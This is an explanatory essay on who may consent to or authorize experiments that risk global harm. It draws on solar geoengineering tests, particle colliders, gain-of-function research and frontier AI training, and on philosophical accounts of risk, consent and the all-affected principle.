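# Who has standing to consent to experiments with global downside risk

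## What counts as an experiment that puts everyone at risk

Some scientific experiments carry a chance, usually a very small one, of harming people all over the world, including people who have never heard of them. Physicists faced this problem when they tested the first atomic bomb and again when they built large particle colliders. Biologists have faced it with altered viruses and climate scientists with proposals to dim sunlight, and people now raise it about the largest artificial intelligence systems. Who may permit or forbid such an experiment is an open question in ethics and political theory, partly because the usual rule for experiments on people, asking each of them first, can't be followed when everyone is at risk.

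A patient invited into a drug trial can say no, and the trial goes ahead with other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is fully informed when a competent person receives full disclosure, understands it and then agrees voluntarily. Requiring informed consent lets one person with no medical training veto some interventions, even when many expert physicians disagree.

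A person can join or refuse a drug trial without affecting anyone else's choice, but nobody can refuse an experiment on the atmosphere in this way. Suppose researchers spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to find out how much they cool the planet, a form of solar geoengineering. As Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer pointed out in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, no one can take part unless everyone does, because taking part just means living under the altered climate. One person's refusal would either stop the experiment for everyone or, if it were not binding, leave that person in the experiment anyway.

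Morrow and colleagues meant experiments large enough to change the climate of a region or the globe, though smaller than a programme meant to offset global warming. To distinguish the effect of sulfate particles from ordinary variation in the weather, researchers might have to inject up to hundreds of kilotons of sulfate a year, and the resulting shifts in rainfall could threaten water supplies and farming for millions of people. Computer models and small field tests fall outside the definition, though they conceded that the line between a small test and a large experiment is fuzzy. Much of the actual conflict has been over small tests.

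### The terms, in one small case

*Global downside risk* is a chance, however small, of serious harm to people all over the world. Small chances count because even a tiny probability, multiplied by the whole human population, can amount to substantial expected harm. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began work at Brookhaven, physicists considered whether it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into a different form of matter. One group put the chance below two in a hundred million over the machine's ten-year life. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002), the physicist Adrian Kent calculated that, with about six billion people alive, this bound allows an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. He added that this is an upper limit, not an estimate, and that the true risk may well be zero. An experiment can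 therefore raise the question of global downside risk even if nobody expects it to do harm.

The other terms are easier to understand with a smaller example. Suppose a university wants to launch a research balloon from a farmer's field outside a town. National law leaves the decision to the aviation authority, which checks the flight plan and approves it. The town council learns of the launch from the newspaper.

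The aviation authority has given an *authorization*, permission from a body that claims the right to decide for others. The farmer has a *veto*, the power to stop an act by refusing, whatever others want, because the university cannot launch without the field, though the farmer may care only about the rent. The town has no veto, but the townspeople can claim *standing*. Because they live under the flight path, they are entitled to have their agreement or objection count in the decision. (In court the word is narrower and means the right to bring a case.) If the university never asks them, it wrongs them, even though it has broken no law and even if the balloon comes down safely in a lake. If it had asked, listened and then launched over their objections, they might still be angry, perhaps rightly, but they could not complain that they hadn't been asked.

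*Consent* is stronger than standing. It is a person's or a people's informed and voluntary agreement, without which the act would wrong them. Someone with standing has a claim to be heard and taken into account, but someone whose consent is required can settle the moral question by refusing, whether or not any law backs the refusal. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets *free, prior and informed consent* as its standard for measures that affect those peoples. If the townspeople in the example were an Indigenous people on their own land, a public meeting the week before the launch would fall well short of that standard.

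Whether the aviation authority had the right to decide for the town at all is a question about its *legitimacy*, a word with two easily confused senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the descriptive sense concerns what people believe about an authority, and the normative sense concerns whether its power is justified. An authority that everybody trusts may still have no right to decide. Morrow and colleagues chose the normative sense for climate experiments because they held that ethical research needs an institution with the right to govern it, not just a reputation for having that right.

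Finally, suppose that several balloons crash and the universities agree to stop launching them near towns until somebody writes safety rules. That is a *moratorium*, an agreed or ordered halt to a kind of work. A government can impose one, a funder can bring one about by withholding money, and scientists can adopt one among themselves. Unlike a veto, it covers a whole class of experiments and usually lasts only until some condition is met.

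### Direct risk and pathway risk

*Direct risk* is the harm that an experiment itself could do, such as a balloon falling on somebody's house. *Pathway risk* is the harm that could come from what the experiment makes possible or more likely, such as a working technology, a published method that other people copy, or a habit of treating a kind of work as normal.

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) shows how much the two can differ. Its researchers, the Keutsch Group, planned a balloon flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021 to test their equipment's steering, power and communications. The balloon would carry no particles and no device for releasing them. The group described the flight as a test of the platform and "not the experiment itself", and noted that by some estimates more than 300 stratospheric balloons had flown in 2019. Even the later experiment,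 by the group's figures, would have released less than two kilograms of calcium carbonate, a substance common in paper and toothpaste. Morrow and colleagues considered a range of quantities that includes a hundred kilotons, which is fifty million times as much. Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker, in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021), wrote that no one thought the particle experiment posed environmental risks.

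The Sámi Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people of northern Europe, still demanded that the organisers cancel the flight. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the council objected to the technology the project sought to develop, which it believed carried a risk of catastrophic consequences. The dangers in the letter included possible sudden warming if the spraying ever stopped and less pressure to give up fossil fuels, according to *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023), a study of the dispute. The project's advisory committee had based its draft plan for public engagement on the principle that no single research project should have to answer for such matters. The council replied that research on this technology should not be treated like other research because the technology's risks were too unusual.

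The researchers were judging the balloon flight, while the council was judging the planet-wide spraying it might lead to. They could both be right, because the flight can be safe even if the spraying is dangerous. In its letter, the council also complained that nobody had consulted the Sámi. That complaint doesn't depend on either risk, and the townspeople who read about the launch in the newspaper had the same one.

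Pathway risk is harder to assess than direct risk because it depends on other people's later decisions. Estimating it means judging how much the experiment raises the chance that somebody uses the technology, and how bad that use would be. People disagree on both. Bodansky and Parker doubt that research leads to use, and cite experiments on fertilizing the ocean with iron so that algae would absorb carbon dioxide. Interest in the method fell after more than a dozen field trials, because they cast doubt on how well it worked. On their view, a safe test can lower the pathway risk by exposing a bad idea before a government in a panic adopts it. On the second question, Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021) traces the fight over research to a disagreement about whether using solar geoengineering could ever be acceptable, which little evidence can settle while the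 use remains hypothetical.

The distinction also affects who gets a say. Under the *all-affected principle*, a common view in democratic theory, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In slides on possible field experiments, Smith (2025) noted that such tests are hard to square with the principle because they affect nobody physically but would heighten the worry about a slippery slope. Hardly anyone has standing over a small test if only direct risk counts as affecting people, but everyone on Earth may have it if pathway risk counts too.

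Some work carries both kinds of risk. In *Existential Risks*, the astronomer Martin Rees described two fears that arose after researchers showed how to make an influenza virus both virulent and easy to transmit. One was that terrorists might use the published method, and the other was that a laboratory with poor containment might do similar work and accidentally release a virus. Such an accident is a direct risk of that laboratory's own experiment, but it is also a risk that the first team's paper made possible.

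### Stopping, tolerating and permitting

Disputes about global risk tend to confuse three different things: giving permission for an experiment, doing nothing to prevent it, and having the power to stop it. Saying that somebody "allowed" an experiment can mean either of the first two.

At the end of March 2021, the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the Harvard balloon, suspended the test flight under pressure from the Sámi Council, according to The Harvard Crimson's *SEAS Sun Blocking Test Flight Postponed*. Strictly speaking, the veto belonged to the company, which could decline to launch without claiming to speak for the Sámi or anyone else who might one day live under a dimmed sky.

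A court can *tolerate* an experiment by declining to stop it. Walter Wagner sued the United States government over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, alleging that it might destroy the Earth. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, held that Wagner lacked legal standing. A plaintiff must show an actual injury, a causal link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a favourable ruling would help. The judges found that Wagner had only a speculative fear. They added that the American government did not control CERN, the European organisation that owns and runs the machine, and that CERN was not a party to the case, so a ruling for Wagner would not have affected the collider. It kept running, but the court had not decided whether it was safe or whether CERN was entitled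 to run it.

Someone who *permits* an experiment on other people's behalf decides that a risk is acceptable, and that decision is supposed to hold for everyone who would bear it. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have called off the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million. Kent could find no calculation behind the number, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, thought Compton had made it up. Whatever its origin, one man reported this threshold for a risk to everyone alive. Half a century later, theoretical physicists and administrators developed the criteria for going ahead with a collider at Brookhaven, without broader representatives of the public or professionals in risk management. As Kent understood it, the government authorized the collider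 on the basis of a safety report, but its authors later withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the risk, and Kent knew of no attempt to obtain authorization again.

If people tolerate a risky experiment for long enough, their toleration can be mistaken for permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the literature on legitimacy, calls an authority effective when enough people acquiesce to its claims, but being effective does not give it the right to rule. Similarly, if a laboratory runs a risky experiment for ten years and no court, parliament or neighbour intervenes, this shows that the laboratory can continue, but not that anyone with the right to permit the experiment has done so.

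### The precedents, and the training run

Apart from the Harvard balloon project, which ended in March 2024 without a flight, most experience with these questions comes from biology. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety guidelines. In December 2024 another group of scientists urged that nobody create *mirror life*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses, because immune systems might fail to recognise them.

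*Gain-of-function research* gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, and the disputed cases could make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2014 the United States government paused its funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and lifted the pause in 2017.

A *frontier training run* is the computation that produces an AI model at or beyond the limit of existing capability. The model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful values. Over weeks or months, many thousands of specialised chips run data through the model and adjust the numbers a little at a time to improve its outputs. In later stages, the developers also reward it for completing tasks well. They choose the data, the amount of computation and the rewards, but they do not program the resulting abilities by hand, and they find out much of what the model can do by testing it during and after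 the run. Whether the run is an experiment in the same sense as a virus study depends partly on how much of the danger arises during the run and how much comes from what people later do with the model.

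## Whether anyone may impose a risk on people who have not agreed

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compared Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release the AI model GPT-5, to a taxi driver approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passengers, a family of three, whether he should try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes, with a one per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers would of course say no. But the driver did ask them, while Altman had asked hardly anyone among the eight billion people whose lives, in Häggström's view, he might be risking.

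Häggström named three ways in which the comparison fails. First, the probability of harm is known in the taxi case, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. Second, the stakes differ enormously, both in the possible benefit and in the number of lives at risk. Third, the driver asks permission. Häggström thought these differences obliged Altman to show even more restraint than the driver. On the stakes, however, the arithmetic of the taxi case is a poor guide, because five minutes is worth almost nothing and people might reasonably accept some danger for a machine that cured diseases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would let AI development continue if the chance of human extinction were below two per cent, because he hopes that AI would protect people from other catastrophes.

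Asking for consent is also easier in a taxi, where all three passengers can answer before the car reaches the bridge. If one of them refuses, the driver should stop.

The taxi case draws its force from an argument that applies equally to colliders, viruses and the atmosphere:

1. Exposing people to a risk of grave harm without their consent wrongs them.
2. Some experiments expose everyone on Earth to such a risk.
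3. Not everyone on Earth has consented.
4. Those experiments therefore wrong people.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It doesn't quite forbid the experiments, since wronging one person is sometimes necessary to prevent something worse. But whoever ran one would owe a justification to everyone who had not agreed.

### The rule for research subjects

The demand for consent is most familiar from medicine. In 1947 an American court at Nuremberg ruled on German doctors who had experimented on prisoners, and its judgment included ten principles for research on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the Code's best-known line: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential". The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and has revised it many times since. Under the Declaration,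 people who are able to consent may be enrolled only if they freely agree, and participants may withdraw at any time.

The Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki treat consent as agreement to take part in research. Suppose a volunteer in a vaccine trial receives a live virus and goes home to a flatmate. The volunteer has signed a consent form, but the flatmate could catch the virus without having agreed to the risk or even knowing about the trial. Research ethicists call such a person a bystander, and neither document gives bystanders a right to refuse. The Nuremberg Code does limit an experiment's risk to what its humanitarian importance justifies. Under the Declaration, researchers should weigh the risks to the people and groups involved and minimise harm to the environment. A conscientious researcher could read those rules as protecting the flatmate, but they don't give the flatmate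 any say in the risk.

Regulations can exclude bystanders by how they define a human subject. American federal rules define one, roughly, as a living person from or about whom researchers gather samples or personal information. Under that definition, a team that sprayed particles over the whole planet and measured only sunlight would have no human subjects.

Anyone who cites the Nuremberg Code against a global experiment has to explain why the consent rule should extend to people whom the experiment endangers but does not study. These bystanders may not know about the risk and may be unable to leave, which looks like a reason to give them more protection. A possible argument against extending the rule is that the doctors at Nuremberg used people as material, while a physicist who runs a collider isn't using anybody.

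Morrow and colleagues deliberately extended the consent rule to climate experiments. They modelled their ethical principles on those of medical research, and one principle is that researchers must secure the global public's consent in some appropriate form. They accepted that this could not mean getting each person's agreement.

### Why a strict rule would stop the traffic

Requiring consent from everyone put at risk would forbid too much. Every car slightly endangers pedestrians, and every airliner slightly endangers the people whose houses it flies over. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm still violates a person's rights. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, worked out what would happen if every risk required actual consent. One resident of a town could forbid another to drive there, and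 the driver could forbid the first resident's coal fire because its smoke endangers health. Everyone would block everyone else, and Hansson called the result "a society of stalemates".

An obvious solution is to ignore risks below some limit. According to Hansson, the most common proposals put the limit for a deadly risk at one in a hundred thousand or one in a million. But Nozick thought that people who hold that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights have no principled reason to excuse small probabilities of harm, since they don't excuse small thefts. Hansson concluded that the limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights. A limit on each person's risk also ignores how many people bear it, so an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would satisfy even the stricter proposal.

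Another response, that a risk wrongs nobody until it causes harm, faces an objection from Hansson. He describes an engineer who declines to reinforce a bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing under a heavy load. The load crosses safely. If only results count, she acted rightly, which few people would accept, and nobody could have told her beforehand what she ought to do. Some philosophers therefore defend a right against the risk itself, whether or not harm follows. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* cites John Oberdiek's *Towards a Right Against Risking* as part of this debate. Global experiments add another reason to judge an act by its risk, because the worst outcome might leave nobody alive to complain.

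### Exchanging risks on fair terms

Hansson keeps the right not to have risks imposed on one by others and looks for the conditions that override it. He rejects the usual test in risk analysis, under which a risk is acceptable if the total benefits exceed the total risks, because it allows one person's health to be put at risk for somebody else's gain. He also rejects the opposite test, under which a risk must bring a greater benefit to the person who bears it. Under that test, one person could stop all traffic, because strangers' driving puts her at risk without benefiting her.

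Hansson's solution is to let people exchange risks. If everyone may drive, each person bears some risk from other drivers and gets the freedom to drive in return. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. A woman may be at risk from a nearby factory whose products she never buys but a man elsewhere uses, while he is at risk from a factory that makes products she buys. Both gain from a system that allows both factories. Such a system could still be unfair, for example if one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore proposes a rule, which he calls preliminary, that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

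If he is right, ordinary careful driving wrongs nobody, and the premise about consent is false as stated. He could still accept a narrower premise, that exposing people to a grave risk without their consent wrongs them unless the exposure is part of a fair system that benefits them. Anyone using that premise to object to a particular experiment would then have to show that the experiment lies outside any such system.

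There is a good case that the largest experiments lack this mutual exchange of risks. A driver may be a pedestrian tomorrow, but a fisherman in Bangladesh will never run a particle collider or train a frontier model, and he exposes the people who do to no comparable risk. A defender of the experiment can reply that the fisherman gets benefits in exchange, as in the example of the two factories. He relies on vaccines and weather forecasts from the same scientific community that builds colliders, and he may one day take medicines that AI helped to find. Whether the exchange is fair depends on how much of the benefit reaches him. Under Hansson's rule, the people who impose the risk must justify exposing him in particular, and cannot do so just by showing that the total benefits outweigh the total risks.

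The comparison with traffic is also limited, because driving goes on after each fatal crash, so the survivors keep its benefits and can compensate the victim's family. A catastrophe that killed everyone would end both the system of exchange and any possibility of compensation.

### Judging a risk before or after the event

Contractualism offers another way to decide which risks people may impose. In the version the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is right if the agent can justify it to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The agent compares individual people's objections and doesn't add them up. Risk makes it unclear whether each person may object to the chance of harm she faced beforehand (the *ex ante* view) or to the harm she actually suffered (the *ex post* view).

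The Mass Vaccination case in Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) shows the difference between judging a risk by people's prospects beforehand and judging it by what happens to them. A virus will kill a million children unless a government gives them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second fully protects most children, but each has a small chance, say one in a thousand, of getting no protection and dying. If that chance of death is preferable to certain paralysis of a leg, every child has better prospects with the second vaccine. But about a thousand children will then die, and each death is a stronger objection to the second vaccine than a paralysed leg is to the first.

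Frick took the ex ante view, which favours the riskier vaccine. Rüger replied in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists should instead adopt a modified ex post view. Rüger worried, among other things, that Frick's approach gives identified people priority over people who are only statistics.

An example of Hansson's, which he used for a different purpose, illustrates that worry. The managers of a chemical factory with a gas leak can either send a repairman to stop it, with a 90 per cent chance that he dies, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, giving each a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and venting means ten. The repairman has by far the strongest individual objection beforehand, so on the ex ante view the managers should vent the gas. Hansson thought that a rational decision-maker might refuse to send him, out of fairness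 to one man. But suppose that venting would expose all eight billion people in the world to the same one-in-a-thousand risk. The ex ante view would still favour venting, with eight million expected deaths, because the repairman's objection would still be the strongest.

Global experiments also differ from the vaccination. Each child was going to die without a vaccine and so had something to gain from the gamble. Most people exposed to an experiment were in no such danger beforehand. Justifying it to them ex ante would require a benefit that reaches each of them and outweighs, say, a one-in-a-million chance of death. That may be possible, since people cross busy roads for smaller benefits. On a strict ex post view, nothing would justify the experiment, because after the worst outcome every victim would have as strong an objection as anyone could have. But a view that strict would also forbid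 traffic, since somebody is sure to die in it.

Jussi Suikkanen proposed combining the two views, so that people's objections reflect both the harms that occur and the risks they have to live under. His proposal helps with dangers that last for years, but like the others, it has trouble accounting for what makes a global catastrophe distinctive. If objections are considered one at a time, someone who dies along with everyone else has much the same complaint as someone who dies alone. Frick set out to make numbers count without adding complaints together, but when the risk is to all of humanity, it is hard to believe that the sum of those complaints doesn't matter in itself.

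### One in a million, times eight billion

Häggström supposed, for the sake of the calculation, that GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a large number to accept for one product. However, each person's risk would be about the same as the risk a driver in a rich country accepts on a trip of a few hundred kilometres. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, or 8,000 in less than three days.

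The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average of two possible outcomes. The experiment will almost certainly kill no one, but otherwise it will kill everyone. Hansson explained that averages are a good guide when there are enough events for luck to even out. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred more people will survive each year, because accidents are so numerous. Luck can't even out over a single event that could end human life, so the average is not a good guide to it.

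Häggström was cautious for a related reason. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss resembles Pascal's wager, in which even a slight chance of eternal reward makes belief in God the best bet. Decision theorists still dispute such reasoning. Häggström thought the 8,000 deserved very serious weight, but he would not call the risk forbidden on that basis alone.

Small risks also accumulate. Häggström pointed out that if Aaronson's two per cent applied separately to each new model, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases. The chance of surviving thirty-five releases would be 0.98 to the power of thirty-five, or just under half. At a risk of one in a million per experiment, the chance of survival would fall that far only after nearly 700,000 experiments. It is therefore hard to judge one experiment without asking how many others would go ahead on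 the same terms.

These sums assume that the experiment exposes everyone, but some of the disputed experiments don't. The Harvard balloon flight would have carried no particles, so it could have exposed people on other continents only through pathway risk. Before the first atomic test, physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They now know that it couldn't have, but the people in charge in 1945 did not. A report on the question, issued the following year, found ignition very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable". If exposure depends on what the decision-makers know when they act, as it does for the engineer and her bridge, then the test exposed everyone.

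Expert reassurance doesn't settle the matter either. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. He would say he knew it was unloaded, but he would still object if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. People who hear from experts that an experiment is safe have at least as much reason for caution, because the experts may be wrong.

### Eight thousand refusals

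An experiment that needs everyone's consent has almost no chance of getting it, even when nearly everyone is willing. If one in a million of the world's eight billion people refuses, the experiment faces 8,000 vetoes. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing and decides independently of the rest, the probability that all eight billion agree is about *e* to the power of minus 8,000, which is a decimal point followed by more than three thousand zeros before the first nonzero digit. About two billion of these people are also children too young to consent to such an experiment.

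In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Hansson rejected informed consent for engineering projects that affect whole groups, because the people affected can't be identified precisely and giving each of them a veto isn't realistic. His main objection was that informed consent invites people to accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they should help develop the alternatives. For example, residents who can only accept or refuse a balloon launch near their town cannot suggest another site.

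Häggström agreed that the medical rule doesn't transfer. He wrote that giving everyone a veto would halt the technological progress that has made societies rich, but that without one some people would bear effects they hadn't consented to. He concluded that AI companies would still need democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. Morrow and colleagues likewise substitute the legitimacy of an institution for each person's agreement.

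### Consent that nobody gave

Sigal Samuel (2024), in *Objection 1*, part of an article for Vox, disputed the claim that the public, by using AI companies' products, has already agreed to what the companies do. Samuel argued that consent has to be informed and free, but few users know how much energy the systems consume, and many people take up a technology because they fear falling behind at work. Samuel, a journalist, stayed on the social network X only because it seemed important for the job. Odia Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, also described fear of being left behind as a reason people adopt AI. Samuel added that consenting to use a chatbot does not mean consenting to the attempt to build a machine that outstrips humans.

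Consent through use also comes too late to permit training, because nobody can use a model until a company has trained it. It also leaves out everyone who doesn't use the model. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that was about one person in eighty worldwide, and the other seventy-nine would have shared any global risk. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects, on behalf of users and non-users alike, that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted the chatbots.

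People probably don't consent to such experiments just by living in a society that allows them. David Hume made a similar argument about consent to government in 1748. He wrote that a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone who objects to an experiment on the atmosphere has no way to leave at all.

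Hypothetical consent is the claim that people would have agreed to a risk if they had considered it on fair terms. Doctors reason this way when an unconscious patient needs surgery, but the surgery is for her benefit and she can't answer. Most adults exposed to a global experiment can answer, and a guess about what they would say is a poor justification for exposing those who have already refused.

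The method also requires people to reach the same answer, and Hansson doubted that they would. John Rawls argued that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would guard against the worst outcome. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise the expected benefit. People following Rawls's rule would refuse a one-in-a-million chance of extinction whenever the alternative is safe, while those following Harsanyi's would accept it if the benefit is large enough. Aaronson and Häggström both take extinction from AI seriously but disagree about how much of that risk is tolerable. Hansson also pointed out that if everyone did follow the same rule, the rule would settle the question and the agreement would add nothing.

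A catastrophe could damage or prevent the lives of people who do not exist yet, but nobody can ask for their consent. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) considered whether scientists need future people's consent to make inheritable genetic changes. He found the debate too confused for informed consent to provide a reason to restrict the work. Most recent bioethicists base the consent requirement on individual autonomy, and a person who doesn't exist has no choices for anyone to override. By the same reasoning, scientists can't defend a risky experiment by claiming that later generations consent to it.

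Counting future people greatly increases the expected deaths from a given risk. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> people still to come. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million risk means ten billion expected deaths, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today count. Häggström now avoids this calculation as an impractical detour, since people alive today already have enough reason to object.

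It is also unclear whom the risk would wrong. After an extinction there would be no later people, and even a lesser catastrophe would change who was born, so someone living in a damaged world might never have existed without the damage. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar, 2018) uses Scanlon's contractualism to argue that risky policies can often wrong later people despite this problem. If so, later people are owed a justification even though they cannot give or withhold consent. Someone alive today would have to press that claim for them, and whether anyone may do so depends on who belongs to the group that an experimenter has to ask.

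## Who is entitled to a say

People can be owed a justification for an experiment without being entitled to take part in the decision. Political theorists have proposed several tests of who may take part, which can be tried on the plot of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire builds an enormous gun in Texas and fires sulfur into the stratosphere to cool the planet, which gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Texas is too libertarian to interfere and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice, so foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, used the story to ask who besides the billionaire should have had a say. They also suggested a harder version, in which the United States is well governed and its citizens, who expect to gain, support the gun.

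### Being affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world should have a say over the gun. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He doubted that anyone would find a better general rule, but he recalled a friend in Latin America who had suggested, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections.

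The philosopher Robert Goodin showed that the principle reaches further than it first appears to, because who is affected depends on what is decided. If Texans vote on the gun, rejecting it affects the billionaire and his staff, while approving it affects farmers in India. Nobody can tell which group should have voted until the vote is over. The wording of the ballot matters too. A vote on where to put the gun affects mainly Texans, but whoever wrote that ballot has already excluded the question of whether to have a gun at all. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would therefore give a say to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He concluded that this means almost everyone in the world for almost any decision.

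Goodin was not worried about including too many people, because if people vote purely on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and won't change the result. That assumption is hard to believe for a disputed experiment, where such people may vote out of national pride or dislike of billionaires. David Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defended a narrower rule that includes only the people a decision actually affects.

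Both versions handle small risks poorly. If a dangerous experiment goes well, it may actually affect almost nobody, so on Owen's version we would learn only afterwards who had been entitled to a say. Goodin's "probably" is also awkward, because an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone probably won't harm anyone. The principle covers global downside risk only if exposure to a risk counts as an effect on a person's interests, whether or not harm follows. Anyone who accepts a right not to be exposed to the risk itself should accept this.

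Anna Stilz raises a different objection in the volume that Fung and Gray introduce. She argues that a people with shared values and priorities cannot govern itself if outsiders who don't share them influence its decisions. This objection is strong against letting foreigners vote on a country's schools, but weak when the country is about to release something that will cross its borders. Laura Valentini, in the same volume, would have decision-makers consider affected interests almost everywhere, but denies that being affected is enough to entitle someone to a share in the decision. On her view, the Indian farmers would be owed consideration but not necessarily a vote.

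### Being subject to authority

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, used a more restricted test, often called the all-subjected principle. He argued that a democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, in institutions where they can take part. Border guards detain and deport foreigners, so foreigners as well as citizens should have a say in how the border is controlled. Abizadeh rejected the usual reply that a people may decide for itself whom to let in, because a people can't settle its own membership by voting without first settling who may vote. He concluded that the democratic public has no natural boundary.

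Abizadeh describes coercion as either removing a person's options directly, as when police hold somebody back, or threatening a penalty. Both subject one person to the will of another. Under this test, people who must obey American law would have a say in the law that permits the gun, and so would foreign soldiers whom that law threatens with arrest. An Indian farmer whose rains failed would have no obvious claim, because nobody had threatened her or given her an order. One could argue that changing the climate on purpose directly removes her options. But that argument doesn't cover accidents such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, even though the people the virus kills had at least as strong a claim to be asked as a traveller turned back at a border.

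The all-subjected principle therefore leaves out most of the people a global accident would harm. Abizadeh did not offer it as the only basis for having a say. He wrote that he left the all-affected principle aside because his argument didn't need it, not because he rejected it.

### Living nearby

In practice, people who live near an experiment often have the best chance of being heard, through planning hearings and local elections. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin looked for a principled reason to draw electorates by geography. Neighbours tend to deal with one another more often, on more subjects, more deeply and more predictably than strangers do, so it makes sense for them to decide things together. He concluded that proximity was only a proxy for those dealings, and that it has become a poor one now that people can greatly affect others far away.

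Distance still matters for some experiments. If a laboratory leaks a virus, its neighbours will probably catch it first, and they may have only days to react. For a black hole that swallowed the planet, distance would make no difference. A test based on residence also lets the experimenter choose the voters. The billionaire could look for a county that wanted the jobs, and people downwind on other continents would have no say. (Indigenous peoples have a further claim over their own lands, which rests on more than living nearby.)

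### Having the most to lose

Many theorists think that influence should grow with a person's stake. Melissa Lane, another contributor to the volume, argues that the people most affected by climate change have a right to greater consideration and influence than everyone else. Her view would give more say over the gun to farmers who depend on the monsoon and to countries too poor to rebuild after a storm. A rich country that could buy food elsewhere would still have a say, but a smaller one.

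Weighting votes by stakes requires someone to measure the stakes, and Goodin warned that people asked to report their own will exaggerate to gain votes. He preferred one vote each, provided the same body decides many different matters, so that people with little at stake in one have more at stake in another. A body set up to judge a single experiment would lack that balance. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare several ways of weighting votes, including one that gives everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like.

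The most exposed people may also disagree among themselves. Farmers in a region that is becoming too hot to work in could have more to lose than anyone if sulfur released to cool the planet disrupts the rains, and more to gain if it cools their fields. If an experiment might kill everyone, everyone is equally exposed, but people still differ in how much they would gain if it went well.

For experiments that endanger the whole world, the best test of who has standing seems to be the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects. The other tests leave out people who could die. Exposure to the risk is a better guide to whose objections deserve the most weight. Neither test shows that any single person may veto the experiment.

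### Speaking for people who cannot speak

Future people cannot vote, but Goodin pointed out that the principle concerns affected interests, which someone else can represent. Guardians already do this for children and for people too ill to decide. This works because a guardian usually knows and cares about the person, but we know and care less about people the further in the future they live. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts thirty years, a person will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, three centuries from now (Goodin's figure of 256 seems to be a slip). Nobody can care as a parent would about a thousand strangers, each of whom has a thousand other ancestors in the same position.

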